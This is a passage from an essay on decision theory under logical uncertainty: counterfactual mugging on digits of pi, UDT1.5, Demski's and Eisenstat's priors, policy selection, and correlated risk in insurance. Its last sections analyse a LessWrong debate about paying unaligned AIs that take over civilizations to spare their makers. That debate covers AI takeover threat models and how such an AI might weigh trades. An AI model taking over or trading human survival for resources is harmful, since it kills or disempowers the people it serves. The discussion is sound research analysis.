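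Suppose, to simplify, that the only checks are the 1,000 steps of a calculation of the digit, all equally likely. A theory with the wrong parity has to break at least one step, so the best such theory has a quality of 0.999, and the best theory with the right parity has a quality of 1. These numbers measure how much arithmetic each parity breaks. They don't add up to 1, and turning them into odds would require a further rule.

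The workshop abandoned the scores because they gave bad logical counterfactuals. Under the proposed rule, A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. This was meant to ensure that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B, but several theories can tie for most consistent. Peano arithmetic can be consistently extended with either the statement that it is consistent or the statement that it is not, and both extensions have a quality of 1. Under the rule, Peano arithmetic therefore counterfactually implies both statements. Likewise, if the best theories with an odd digit included one where the predictor pays and one where it doesn't, an odd digit would counterfactually imply both outcomes.

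### Sampling proofs

The attempt that succeeded turns the shorter-proof rule into probabilities. You generate random proofs in Peano arithmetic, with longer proofs less likely, and throw out the invalid ones. To find out what would happen if a program paid, you keep only the proofs of statements of the form "if the program pays, it gets amount X". The probability of each amount is the share of those proofs whose conclusion names it.

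Suppose each extra line halves a proof's chance of appearing. If a 10-line proof shows that paying yields −$100, and a 20-line proof reaches an absurd figure by first showing that the program never pays, the absurd figure gets a probability of 1/1,025. A large enough absurd figure could still distort the expected value, so the method relies on such proofs being much longer than the sensible ones. It also fails on Eisenstat's program that chooses between $5 and an option worth $10, because the sensible answer has no proof in Peano arithmetic and so can't be sampled.

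You can sample proofs from an inconsistent theory in the same way. Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd" proves everything if the digit is even. But a proof that uses the contradiction has to include a calculation of the digit, so sampling rarely produces one. A logical prior can then be a weighted list of theories, some of them inconsistent.

One problem remained. If the chooser gives equal weight to a theory with an even digit and one with an odd digit, it will accept a slightly favourable bet on the digit instead of calculating it. Slepnev dealt with this by borrowing from a proposal of Dai's called UDT2, in which the chooser picks the next program to run instead of picking an action. The resulting algorithm, UDT1.5, works as follows:

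1. Start with a program that describes the world and returns a payoff, and with a list of weighted theories.
2. For each program *B* that you might run, repeatedly draw a theory according to the weights and draw a random valid proof from it. Keep the proofs that say what payoff follows if you run *B*.
3. Average those payoffs to estimate the value of running *B*.
4. Run the program with the highest estimate, give it whatever you have observed, and do what it returns.

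A finite number of sampled proofs is enough to estimate the probabilities to any accuracy you like.

### UDT1.5 on a digit of pi

Suppose the billionth digit is in fact even, and the prior gives a weight of one half each to arithmetic in which it is even and arithmetic in which it is odd. In the mugging, the predictor tests your program by making it compute an even digit. In the ordinary bet, you win $12 if the digit is odd and lose $10 if it is even.

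| Program | Payoff in the even theory | Payoff in the odd theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mugging: calculate the digit, pay only if it is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet: accept | −$10 | +$12 | +$1 |
| Bet: decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet: calculate the digit, accept only if it is odd | $0 | +$12 | +$6 |

UDT1.5 pays the predictor $100 without calculating anything. When offered the bet, it runs the program that calculates the digit, finds that the digit is even, and declines. If its only options had been to accept or decline, it would have accepted and lost $10.

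The result for the mugging depends on how the predictor tests the program. Suppose the predictor runs it without changing its calculation. A program that calculates the digit and pays only if the digit is odd would pay and collect $10,000 in the odd theory, and would refuse and lose nothing in the even theory. Its average would be $5,000, more than the $4,950 from always paying, so UDT1.5 would choose it and then refuse the predictor's request. Even with a weighted list of theories, it is therefore still necessary to specify what the predictor edits.

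UDT1.5 also needs someone to supply the weights, and it is as calibrated as the weights it is given. Slepnev says only that the algorithm handles the mugging "given a suitable prior". Equal weights on the two parities would also be impartial between Dai's paperclip and staples agents. The algorithm doesn't protect a chooser from a predictor that deliberately picks an even digit, because the weights don't depend on how the predictor chose its question.

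### The paradox of ignorance

Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes a different prior for the same purpose. Demski wanted an updateless agent to behave like an ordinary updating agent wherever impossible worlds don't affect the real one. This requires a prior that leads the agent to endorse in advance the way proofs will change its beliefs.

Not every way of learning from proofs has this property. Christiano gave an example in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes as an algorithm for reasoners who cannot satisfy all the constraints of logical consistency. Two agents want to know whether every number has a certain property, and a calculation can check any one number. The weaker agent cannot do these calculations, so it asks about the numbers 1 and 2 and learns that both have the property. Suppose it began with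 a credence of 0.5 in the general claim, and thought that if the claim were false, each number would have an even chance of having the property. Its credence rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

The stronger agent calculated those two cases before it formed any credence about the general claim. It already gives them a probability of 1, so it learns nothing from being told about them. If its credence in the general claim also starts at 0.5, it has to work out harder cases, such as 3 and 4, to reach 0.8. The agent that knows more therefore learns more slowly. Christiano called this the paradox of ignorance.

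*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* denies that it is a paradox. On this view, the stronger agent knows other reasons why the simple cases hold, so it has less need of the general claim to explain them. A commenter replied that this works only if those reasons are connected. If each case holds for a separate reason, a long run of successes looks increasingly like an unexplained coincidence, and the general claim should gain credence. The commenter also pointed out that the natural way to teach the weaker agent the first two cases is to have it update on them, which gives a credence of 0.8 in the general claim. An agent that knows both cases and still has a credence of 0.5 must also believe that the cases are weaker evidence for the general claim.

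Demski blames the paradox on treating a proof from outside differently from a proof that the agent finds itself. The remedy is for the agent to learn from both the same way, by conditioning its prior on the statement that a proof exists. For some sets of sentences, such as "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", arithmetic proves that exactly one is true. A prior has naturalistic logical updates if its probabilities for the sentences in any such set add up to 1 once it conditions on "arithmetic proves that exactly one of these is true".

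To build such a prior, Demski draws sentences at random and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process accepts it. The consistency check uses only propositional logic and some rules about provability, including the rule that anything provable in arithmetic is true. A program can always finish this check, so the process avoids the dead end that stopped the workshop's first attempt. If a sentence and its negation both contradicted the accepted sentences, those sentences would already have failed the check. The process can accept a false statement about a digit because the check includes no arithmetic.

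In the comments, Slepnev said he was not attached to the prior in UDT1.5 but was suspicious of conditioning on a sentence's provability instead of its truth. Demski answered that an updateless agent does not automatically trust what its future self proves, and would want to remove any built-in habit of accepting it as true.

This prior's odds for a digit depend on how it draws sentences. If it draws "the digit is odd" twice as often as "the digit is even", and no other sentence affects the result, "odd" gets a probability of 2/3. The prior need not be calibrated to any frequency or impartial between two parties unless somebody chooses the drawing rule to make it so.

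### Misleading someone with true theorems

*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski's follow-up post, shows that anyone who learns from proofs in this way can be manipulated by someone who says only true things. The simplest version of the result, mainly due to Garrabrant, applies to any computable prior that obeys propositional logic and gives every theorem nonzero probability.

Suppose your credence in "the digit is odd" is 1/2. There is always a theorem *t* to which you would give a probability of at most 1/2 if you supposed the digit was odd. Otherwise your credences would separate all theorems from all refutable statements, which no program can do. Somebody then proves to you that if the digit is odd, *t* is true, which holds trivially because *t* is a theorem. If your probability for *t* given "odd" was exactly 1/2, the proof rules out "odd and not *t*", which had a quarter of your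 credence, and your credence in "odd" falls to 1/3. Further theorems of the same kind reduce it to 1/5, then 1/9. Seven in total would reduce it to 1/129, below the break-even point of 1/101 in Nesov's game, so paying would look like a bad policy if you set your odds after hearing the proofs. Other theorems could raise it again. Demski proved a similar result for updates on provability, and worried that a mathematician working alone could be misled in the same way by looking for proofs in an unlucky order.

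In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski presents a prior found by Eisenstat that limits how far proofs can move a sentence's probability. It also draws a random sequence of sentences and checks only that they are propositionally consistent. But it treats the sequence as the order in which the reasoner will learn truths. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the next one in the sequence. An undecided sentence could always be next, so its probability never falls below the chance of drawing it. The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends on which sentences somebody eventually proves, not on the order. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* sets out to extend the idea from random sentences to random programs that print lists of sentences.

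Eisenstat's prior has some of the third kind of fairness, safety against a chosen question, because it limits how far an opponent can move your odds by choosing which theorems to show you. But the limit may be weak. If the chance of drawing "the digit is odd" is one in a billion, your credence in that statement could still fall to one in a billion. The prior also doesn't stop a predictor from choosing an even digit.

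By then Demski had come to doubt the argument for naturalistic updates. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* concedes that the earlier prior did not really have its intended property, because it allowed for the possibility that its future self would hold a proof of a sentence that arithmetic does not prove. Demski had also assumed that to approve of your future self's plans, you must be able to predict how its beliefs will respond to each proof, but you can trust someone's probabilities without knowing what they will be. Demski suggested that a very simple prior might be enough, as long as it trusted a good procedure for learning from proofs later.

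### What a thin prior would have to do

Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, states what is missing more generally. An agent that learns a mathematical fact may stop caring about worlds where the fact is false, which brings it into conflict with its earlier self. A "thin" logical prior would let the agent use what it learns without creating this conflict. It would have to meet four requirements:

- Computing the prior more precisely must not bring in any new mathematical facts.
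- The prior must know what the agent's possible policies would lead to.
- It must be able to make use of the results of later calculations.
- It must tell us more about the agent than that the agent does whatever it once judged best.

The last requirement rules out what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior, a set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to calculate next. An agent with a small prior never wants to overrule itself, but only because it handed over every decision at the start. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that people understood well and that could learn from later calculations.

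Logical inductors fail the first requirement. Suppose an inductor is given enough axioms to define the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of pi, but is shown no theorems. On day 10, its probability for each value of the digit is at best about 50%. On day 10<sup>100</sup>, its probability is close to 0 or 1, because some of its traders have calculated the digit. By then, the inductor no longer provides the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out the other way. Garrabrant had made the same complaint in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, noting that an inductor has no prior to go back to.

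Eisenstat's prior meets this requirement better, since computing it more precisely involves only propositional logic. For the same reason, it initially contains almost no information about the consequences of policies, not even that a program with the single instruction "pay" will pay. UDT1.5 derives these consequences from its sampled proofs, but it has no source for its weights.

Benson-Tilsen allows a thin prior to have some facts built in. The agent will refuse to pay a predictor that uses one of these facts in place of a coin flip, but its earlier and later selves agree on this because it knew the fact from the start. The prior could therefore include 1 + 1 = 2, which deals with Dai's most extreme example, though someone still has to decide which other facts to build in.

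Benson-Tilsen also considers that a thin prior might be a system that takes a table of supposed results and gives a best guess about everything else, rather than a set of probabilities. You could enter "odd" for a digit that is really even and ask whether the predictor pays. The system would estimate both what the impossible world contains and how likely it is, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that the right answers may depend partly on human judgment. Christiano agreed in a comment, but thought a prior that was merely "not actively bad" ought to be possible.

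In 2025, Demski and colleagues still had no such prior. They report that in 2023 Soto and Demski had added enough conditions to logical induction to define an updateless chooser, but not a very good one. They now hope to add further conditions, for instance that a reasoner that believes a general statement should believe each of its instances, even those too long for the inductor to assign a probability to. This would help the reasoner apply what it knows about the results of its behaviour to those longer sentences.

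### Judging a policy by its average reward

Another approach is to judge each strategy by how it would have done over many problems, without using a prior. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) places each decision in an infinite sequence of decision problems and gives the chooser a finite list of strategies. Before each decision, the chooser calculates what each strategy would have earned on average over the earlier problems. It switches to the best strategy only if that strategy's average is higher than the current one's by more than a small margin. Demski assumes that the chooser can reliably work out what each strategy would have earned.

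A mugging can be run on each decimal digit of pi in order. The first ten are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which seven are odd. Always paying would collect $70,000 and pay out $300, for an average gain of $6,970 per game, while always refusing would gain nothing. If half the digits are even in the long run, the average for paying approaches $4,950. The chooser therefore pays, even if it knows every digit. Demski compares this to pretending that you don't know which problem in the sequence you are facing.

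Demski proves that the chooser's own average ends up within the margin of the best strategy's average. The theorem assumes that every strategy's average converges and that a good strategy can eventually make up for early mistakes. If one early decision affects everything afterwards, the chooser ignores that effect and may do badly.

The results are calibrated automatically because the frequencies in the sequence replace the prior. If the games used the leading digits of successive powers of 3, the chooser would follow Benford's law without being given it. If every game used the fact that 1 + 1 = 2, always paying would average −$100 and the chooser would refuse, so it never has to treat simple arithmetic as uncertain.

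But the chooser's decision depends on which sequence someone picks. The second, sixth and seventh decimals of pi are even, and in a sequence made up only of such positions, paying loses $100 every time. The chooser would then refuse to pay on the second decimal, although it would pay on the same decimal in the full sequence. Demski notes that the sequence acts as a prior. This is the reference class problem again, with decision problems in place of numbers. As a rule of thumb, Demski suggests choosing the broader sequence unless you have information against it, but does not expect anyone to find a universal one.

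How fair the method is in the other two senses also depends on the sequence. Dai's two agents each increase their average output by swapping if they count all the digits of pi, but the paperclip agent only loses if they count just the odd digits. If the sequence consists of the games actually run, a predictor that runs the game only on even digits can still win the first game but can't keep winning, because the chooser soon stops paying.

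### Letting an early inductor choose the policy

Later in 2017, Demski decided that *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* had a better method, because it avoids placing a decision arbitrarily in a sequence. The method uses a logical inductor in two stages. For decision number *n*, it uses the market of day *f*(*n*) to choose a policy for acting on the prices of day *n*, where *f* is a slowly growing function. Demski's example is log *n*, which would use the market of day 6 to choose the policy for decision number 1,000,000.

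On day 6, the market has no prices for sentences about a decision that far ahead, so it estimates how well each policy does for an unknown decision that would also come to it. If you round the logarithm down, that means any decision from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999. This still involves a reference class, but *f* and the market's own prices determine it.

In the mugging, the early market favors paying as long as the digit is too hard for it to calculate. In the ordinary bet, it can select the policy "accept if the later price of 'odd' is high enough", because it predicts that the later market will be better informed. The method therefore handles both cases much as UDT1.5 does. When Christiano asked how the method differed from UDT2, Demski replied that it was precisely defined, unlike UDT2, and that it was only mostly updateless, to a degree set by *f*.

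These results hold only in the long run. If *f* grows more slowly, an agent using the method pays on easier logical coins, but it chooses its policy using a cruder market. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" for this reason. The method also commits the agent to a policy that may prevent it from thinking further about which policy is best.

Demski believed the method failed on the Troll Bridge problem, whatever *f* is. In this problem, a program earns $5 for staying put and $10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses as one of its random experiments. The early market eventually finds an argument that crossing earns nothing, and from then on the program crosses only as an experiment. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Christiano doubted it.

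Policy selection is calibrated in the long run for digits that the early market cannot predict, because the inductor's prices for such digits approach their frequencies. It is impartial only if the early prices happen to be impartial. A predictor that always picks even digits would lose its advantage once the early prices reflected the pattern. In a single game, however, a predictor that knows the digit can still win $100 from a chooser whose early prices do not reflect it.

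The remaining question is how early the choosing stage should be. In *Predictable Exploration*, which describes a forerunner of the method, Demski had already asked which is the earliest stage we would be willing to give power to. Stuart Armstrong, responding to the later post, suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding then what to do about them, but Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor even to recognise one. Richard Ngo proposed adding a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a market that knows too little. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because you would have to know in advance which information you wanted to use.

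*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives the decision to your most recent past self that could have made the commitment and had an opinion about its results, on the grounds that later selves know more. For a digit of pi, that could be you the day before you calculated it. Demski would prefer to follow people's intuitions about which facts to set aside, and points out that an agent that sets aside too many may give control to beings we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too few may miss the benefits of cooperation.

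## When the mathematical fact fixes a chance

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the digit fully determines what happens. Once you work out that it is even, you know the predictor will ask for $100. Other mathematical facts determine only how likely an event is, like the digit that sets how often the engineer's lamp flashes red. You can then be uncertain about both the fact and the event. Averaging over both is often enough, but it can mislead you badly when the same fact sets the odds for many people.

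### Credence times chance

To find the ex ante weight of an outcome, list the hypotheses about the mathematics and give each one a credence. Then work out the chance of the outcome under each hypothesis, multiply, and add up the results:

weight of the outcome = sum of (credence in each hypothesis × chance of the outcome if it is true).

Suppose a coin lands heads with a chance of *d*/10, where *d* is the leading digit of a power of 3 too large for anyone to work out. Benford's law supplies the credences:

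| Leading digit *d* | Credence | Chance of heads | Credence × chance of heads | Credence × chance of two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.4 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.058 | 0.7 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
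| 9 | 0.046 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.344 | 0.179 |

Your credence in heads on a single toss should therefore be 0.344. Your credence in heads on both tosses should be about 0.179, which you get by squaring the chance in each row and then averaging, because both tosses share the same *d*. Squaring 0.344 gives 0.118, which would be right if each toss used a separate power of 3 with its own unknown digit.

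A first head should also raise your credence in a second head from 0.344 to 0.179/0.344, or about 0.52. Like the lamp's first red flash, the first head is evidence about the digit. It lowers your credence that *d* is 1 from 30% to about 9%, and raises your credence that *d* is 9 from under 5% to about 12%.

Now let the predictor use this coin for counterfactual mugging, with the usual $10,000 on heads and $100 on tails. Before you know the digit, the policy of paying is worth

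0.344 × $10,000 − 0.656 × $100 ≈ $3,375.

If you find out that *d* is 1, the chance of heads falls to 0.1 and the policy is still worth $910. So you can give no weight to impossible worlds and still think paying was the better policy, because the coin really could have landed heads. Learning the fact would reverse the advice only if it put the chance of heads below 1/101.

### Why a shared fact is bad for insurance

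For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, only the average matters. A bet that pays $10 on heads is worth $3.44, and a hundred such bets are worth $344, whether or not the tosses share a digit.

Insurance is different, because a fund has to pay all its claims out of what its members put in. Suppose a hundred people each toss a coin of this kind and lose $1,000 if it lands heads. Each person's expected loss is $344. They each pay $500 into a fund, which can cover up to 50 losses in full. If every coin depends on a separate unknown digit, the fund has less than one chance in a thousand of running short.

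If all the coins depend on the same digit, your credence that the fund will run short should be about 26%. The fund will almost certainly run short if *d* is 6 or more, and will do so nearly half the time if *d* is 5. Recruiting a million members would leave your credence about the same, since new members add claims as well as money. If *d* is 9, about 90 of the original hundred people lose, so the $50,000 fund faces about $90,000 in claims.

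Every member's credence in a loss is 0.344 in both cases, so you can't tell whether the fund is sound just by asking each member how likely they are to lose. You also need to know how many of them would lose together under each hypothesis.

### A bargain over who controls the universe

In Dai's bargain, the millionth digit of pi determines which of two agents controls the universe. The digit is odd in the story, so the paperclip agent has control. If it were even, the staples agent would. The agent in control can either make 10<sup>10</sup> of its own favourite object or hand over control and let the other agent make 10<sup>20</sup> of its favourite. Let *q* be the weight on "even". The paperclip agent can expect (1 − *q*) × 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips by keeping control, or *q* × 10<sup>20</sup> if the agents agree to swap. The swap is better for it if *q* is above about one in 10 billion,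 and better for the staples agent if the weight on "odd" is above the same figure. The two agents could therefore have very different priors and still agree on the deal.

The exact prior matters more when there is less to gain from swapping. If swapping only doubled the output, the paperclip agent would want the deal when *q* was above 1/3 and the staples agent when *q* was below 2/3. An agent could then block the deal by insisting on a prior that suited it.

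The choice of prior doesn't change which agent actually gives up resources. The digit is odd in every possible world, so the paperclip agent gives up 10<sup>10</sup> real paperclips, and the staples agent would have reciprocated only if the digit were even, which is impossible. If the digit instead only set the bias of a coin, and a separate toss in each of many universes decided which agent took control, each agent would control some universes and both would actually give up resources for the other.

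Dai also describes a more ordinary case, in which two people are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them, and Dai treats these as questions about logical facts. They could fix the weights on their two sets of goals now, though those weights will probably look wrong once they learn the facts. They could have the AI set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. Or they could follow the staples agent's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do now. Dai asks which option is right but does not answer.

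In a small example, one partner wants forests, the other wants libraries, and the AI will have 100 units of resources. Each unit makes ten forests or one library if some mathematical fact holds, and one forest or ten libraries if it doesn't. Both partners think the two cases are equally likely.

Suppose the partners agree now to count a forest and a library as equally valuable. The AI will put all its resources into whichever takes fewer to make, producing 1,000 of one and none of the other, so each partner expects 500. If they wait, a standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two outputs, will split the resources equally. The lucky partner will get 500 and the unlucky one 50, so each expects 275.

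Fixing the weights early is nearly twice as good on average, but it leaves one partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wants to be sure of the first 50 libraries should prefer to wait. If they wait, the partners also don't need to agree on a prior. Both options divide the output of a single project, so there is something real to divide whichever way the fact turns out.

### Insurance against losing control to AI

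Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) began a long debate on LessWrong that applied this kind of reasoning to whole civilizations. Many AI researchers fear that people will fail at alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its makers want, and that an unaligned AI will then take over and kill everyone. Matolcsi proposes that any civilization that keeps control of its AI should reward unaligned AIs that spare their makers, for example by giving an AI ten planets in return for leaving its makers one. In the main version, these civilizations run simulations to decide which AIs to reward.

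After reading the comments, Matolcsi described the plan as an insurance contract between young civilizations that don't yet know how likely they are to succeed. The ones that succeed give something up to help the ones that fail. The two sides may never be able to communicate, so each has to work out what the other would do, as you and the predictor do in counterfactual mugging.

The insurance might require few resources. Matolcsi would be surprised if sparing humanity delayed an AI's spread through space by more than a year, and estimates that such a delay would lose the AI no more than one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. Nate Soares, whose well-known post argued that decision theory would not save humanity, doubted that the survivors could provide even that much.

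### Credence in survival and the share of branches that survive

Soares's doubt rests on the difference between credence and chance. Suppose history branches at quantum events, as in the many-worlds interpretation. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares explains that a 50% credence in humanity's success doesn't imply that half the branches succeed. Your credence might be 50% because you don't know whether the facts of computer science allow a civilization to bumble its way to alignment or put alignment far out of reach. If they put it out of reach, nearly every branch fails.

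Soares uses a survival share of 2<sup>−75</sup>, or about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, as a threshold, not as an estimate of humanity's prospects. At that share, the survivors could give up their entire universe and still not obtain one star for the lost branches. Soares guesses that the people who actually die would survive in an even smaller share of branches.

The two-layer formula shows why a credence of 50% settles so little. Suppose you give equal credence to alignment being easy and being hard, and an AI charges one hundred-millionth of its universe for sparing its makers. Assume that it values resources in proportion to their amount and counts each branch by its share. In the hard case, each surviving civilization has to cover the lost ones as follows:

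| Share surviving if alignment is easy | Share surviving if it is hard | Average share | What each survivor must pay in the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | One hundred-millionth of its resources |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | About one millionth |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | About one hundred-thousandth |
| Nearly 100% | 2<sup>−75</sup> | 50% | About 400 trillion times everything it has |

Matolcsi suggests giving the AI ten times what it asks for. This would multiply the last column by ten, but the amounts in the first three rows would still be manageable. The insurance works unless failure is almost universal in the hard case.

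How universal it is depends partly on which survivors you count. Soares points out that people in a branch that split off recently would care most about saving you, but few such branches would survive if yours was doomed. There may be many more survivors in branches that split off long ago, but they would also have many more lost populations to look after.

Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that 2<sup>−75</sup> was far too low even for fairly recent splits. Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35 and that Soares thought his own existence lowered the risk of takeover by at least one in 10 billion. Which child Soares's parents had presumably depended on some small quantum event. Changing one such event 35 years ago could therefore shift the survival share by one in 10 billion, and many events could be changed. The same reasoning applied to an extra week of work ten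 years ago still gave one in 10 trillion, billions of times more than 2<sup>−75</sup>.

Greenblatt noticed a weakness in this argument: the estimate averages over facts that determine whether such work helps at all. Suppose Soares's existence saves one branch in 5 billion if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard. At even credences, the average is still one in 10 billion, but the hard case has almost no more survivors than before. The argument shows that Soares should not expect 2<sup>−75</sup> overall, but he had not claimed that. It is weaker evidence about the doomed worlds, where people would need the insurance.

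Matolcsi also argued that anyone who believed in such a tiny share should give up on AI safety and buy malaria bed nets instead. Soares asked in reply whether you would stop trying to save a deterministic universe just because its fate was already determined. I think Soares is right. You can use your overall credence that work on a problem will help when deciding whether to do it, but to price insurance you need the share of survivors under each hypothesis separately.

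When pressed, Soares was less sure about the figure than he had seemed in the early exchanges. His best guess was that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 lucky quantum events if they started in 2024, but he had not thought about it in detail. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if they started 50 years earlier, since that many events could change which people were born.

### Greenblatt's case for agreeing before thinking

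Greenblatt imagines many planets, each of which currently gives itself a 50% chance of losing control to AI. With a little more thought, each could learn that its risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. They would all prefer to insure one another now, but if they think first, the safe planets will see no reason to join. Greenblatt compares this to a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi that anyone could look up.

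Soares objected that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour. Greenblatt replied that you might want to share a pool with that person if you were both ten years old and neither of you had started smoking. Greenblatt also gave an example in which each child has a one-in-ten chance of growing up fabulously rich. If they all promise at age ten to give up a millionth of any such fortune, those who don't become rich can have very good health insurance.

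These examples assume that the members' luck differs. One child in ten grows rich, so somebody can always pay. Greenblatt's planets could be like that, with half of them safe and half doomed. But if a single mathematical fact determines the risk for all of them, either every planet is safe and none needs the insurance, or almost every planet is doomed and almost none can help. The credence that a given planet is safe is 50% in both versions, but when one fact determines the risk for all, agreeing early would not create any survivors.

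Soares thought there was a decent chance that failures are this closely correlated. Much of the probability he assigned to human extinction came from scenarios in which a far more competent civilization could handle the problem but Earth could not come close. In those scenarios, other civilizations that look about as capable as ours are probably doomed too. Pooling risks with them would be little better than pooling with every branch of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

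Greenblatt expected some civilizations that seem about as competent as ours to keep control even if ours doesn't. If takeover is about 85% likely, as Greenblatt understood Soares to believe, Greenblatt expected their share to be above 0.1% even in the worst tenth of the worlds where takeover happens here. That corresponds to the third row of the table, where the insurance still takes few resources. Greenblatt's own rough figures were a 35% risk of takeover and a 30% survival share in the worst tenth of worlds.

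This part of the dispute concerns facts about the second layer. Even if Greenblatt and Soares agreed on a prior and agreed to act on it whatever they learned later, they would still disagree about how many civilizations survive when alignment is hard.

### Who would join, and what else they could buy

Soares's other main objection was adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the people most likely to claim. Suppose 50 out of 100 civilizations will survive. If all 100 join, each survivor must cover one lost civilization. If 40 of the future survivors work out that they are safe and stay away, the remaining 10 must cover five each.

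The scheme prevents this only if its members decide without using what they know about their own competence. Soares compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He describes counterfactual mugging as the sale of a decision that ignores some fact. You can usually ignore a late digit of pi, but competence is much harder to ignore because you need it to judge the offer. A capable civilization would suspect that the others were trying to cheat it, and would find better uses for its money. It might make a deal with the AI that a reckless group within its own borders was most likely to build.

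Greenblatt answered that nobody had to trick a more capable civilization into joining. On Soares's figures, humanity has about a 15% chance of keeping control, so it might turn out to be one of the civilizations that contribute. Nobody has to work out the terms now either, as long as the survivors make good decisions about them later.

Another participant in that exchange pointed out that a successful civilization would leave these decisions to its aligned AI rather than to humans, and that the AI's reasoning need not depend on how competent its makers had been. The AI could take into account every physical fact about a lost civilization's history and set aside only the logical facts that determine what such a history leads to. This seemed to the participant much like setting aside a digit of pi.

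I think this answers the fine-print objection well as far as the payers are concerned. The disagreement about the prior remains, because somebody still has to choose which logical facts the AI should set aside and how likely it should have considered them.

Soares had also argued that distant survivors could not tell which civilizations had existed and failed, so they would spread their money too thinly over civilizations that had never existed. Matolcsi replied that this spreading need not matter. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely kinds of unaligned AI, each kind takes over in a 2<sup>−100</sup> share of the lost branches. Survivors who choose a kind at random will pay each one in a 2<sup>−100</sup> share of the surviving branches. The two fractions cancel, so the deal is as good for each AI as if there were only one kind.

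While Soares and Matolcsi were drawing up a bet on the question for a panel of judges, Soares conceded that this objection was wrong. He also accepted that a non-negligible share of the help from other civilizations might come from obligation under such agreements. But he still thought it more useful to picture nearby aliens buying the survivors of a lost world, often for reasons of their own. On that picture, people should expect a strange future rather than a pleasant one.

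Soares posts on LessWrong under the name So8res, and *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* gathers these exchanges. In one comment he restates the insurance proposal with numbers. Civilizations that survive spend a millionth of their resources on it, one in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times more because of distance, fees and rival offers. Each lost civilization then gets

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one trillionth of a universe.

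If a universe contains about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars, as the 2<sup>−75</sup> threshold implies, that is still about 40 billion stars, but only a ten-thousandth of what Matolcsi allows for a year's delay. So whether the insurance saves the people alive at the time depends on whether the AI mainly wants more material or an early start.

Soares expected other influences to far outweigh payments of this size, including help from civilizations that were simply kind. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely to save people. In a closing reply among So8res's comments, Greenblatt made a wild guess that insurance was 35% likely to matter on his own view of the risks and 20% likely on Soares's, assuming kindness had not already provided most of what insurance could.

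### If alignment is hard everywhere

In the last row of the table, practically nobody survives when alignment is hard. The people who would have rewarded an unaligned AI for sparing its makers live in worlds where the relevant mathematical facts are different, and those worlds are impossible. An unaligned AI that spared its makers would be in the same position as someone who pays the predictor after calculating the digit, because it would give up something real for a reward that nobody can give.

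An updateless AI with a suitable prior might still accept the deal. Suppose it gives a weight of 15% to alignment being easy everywhere and 85% to its being hard everywhere. In the hard case, sparing humans means giving up one hundred-millionth of a universe. If the survivors in the easy case would hand over more than about six hundred-millionths of their resources, the deal is worthwhile by that prior. So the insurance, which required an impossibly large share in the table, now requires nearly as little as in the first row. The participant who compared the logical facts to a digit of pi expected this, arguing that the relevant figure would be based on people's earlier credences rather than 2<sup>−75</sup>.

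Matolcsi at first assumed that the survivors must exist somewhere, and said that anyone who rejected many real branches should not think of the plan as a trade between them. A commenter replied that the argument should work without other branches, so long as the AI was updateless and had a reasonable prior. Matolcsi deferred to this view, but it is hard to say which prior would be reasonable. The 15% reflects some people's uncertainty in 2024. An AI able to take over the world may never have been that uncertain, and it would need a reason to adopt their uncertainty instead of its own. Dai asked about 1 + 1 = 2 because of the same difficulty in choosing a suitable state of uncertainty.

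The survivors could also refuse. If alignment is easy everywhere, they would be giving planets to AIs that never took over anywhere, in return for mercy that nobody needed. Even if humanity did lose in some branches, the survivors are already safe by the time they have to hand over the planets. Matolcsi worried that a later self, safe and a million years old, would no longer want to give up ten good planets, and so hoped to commit now.

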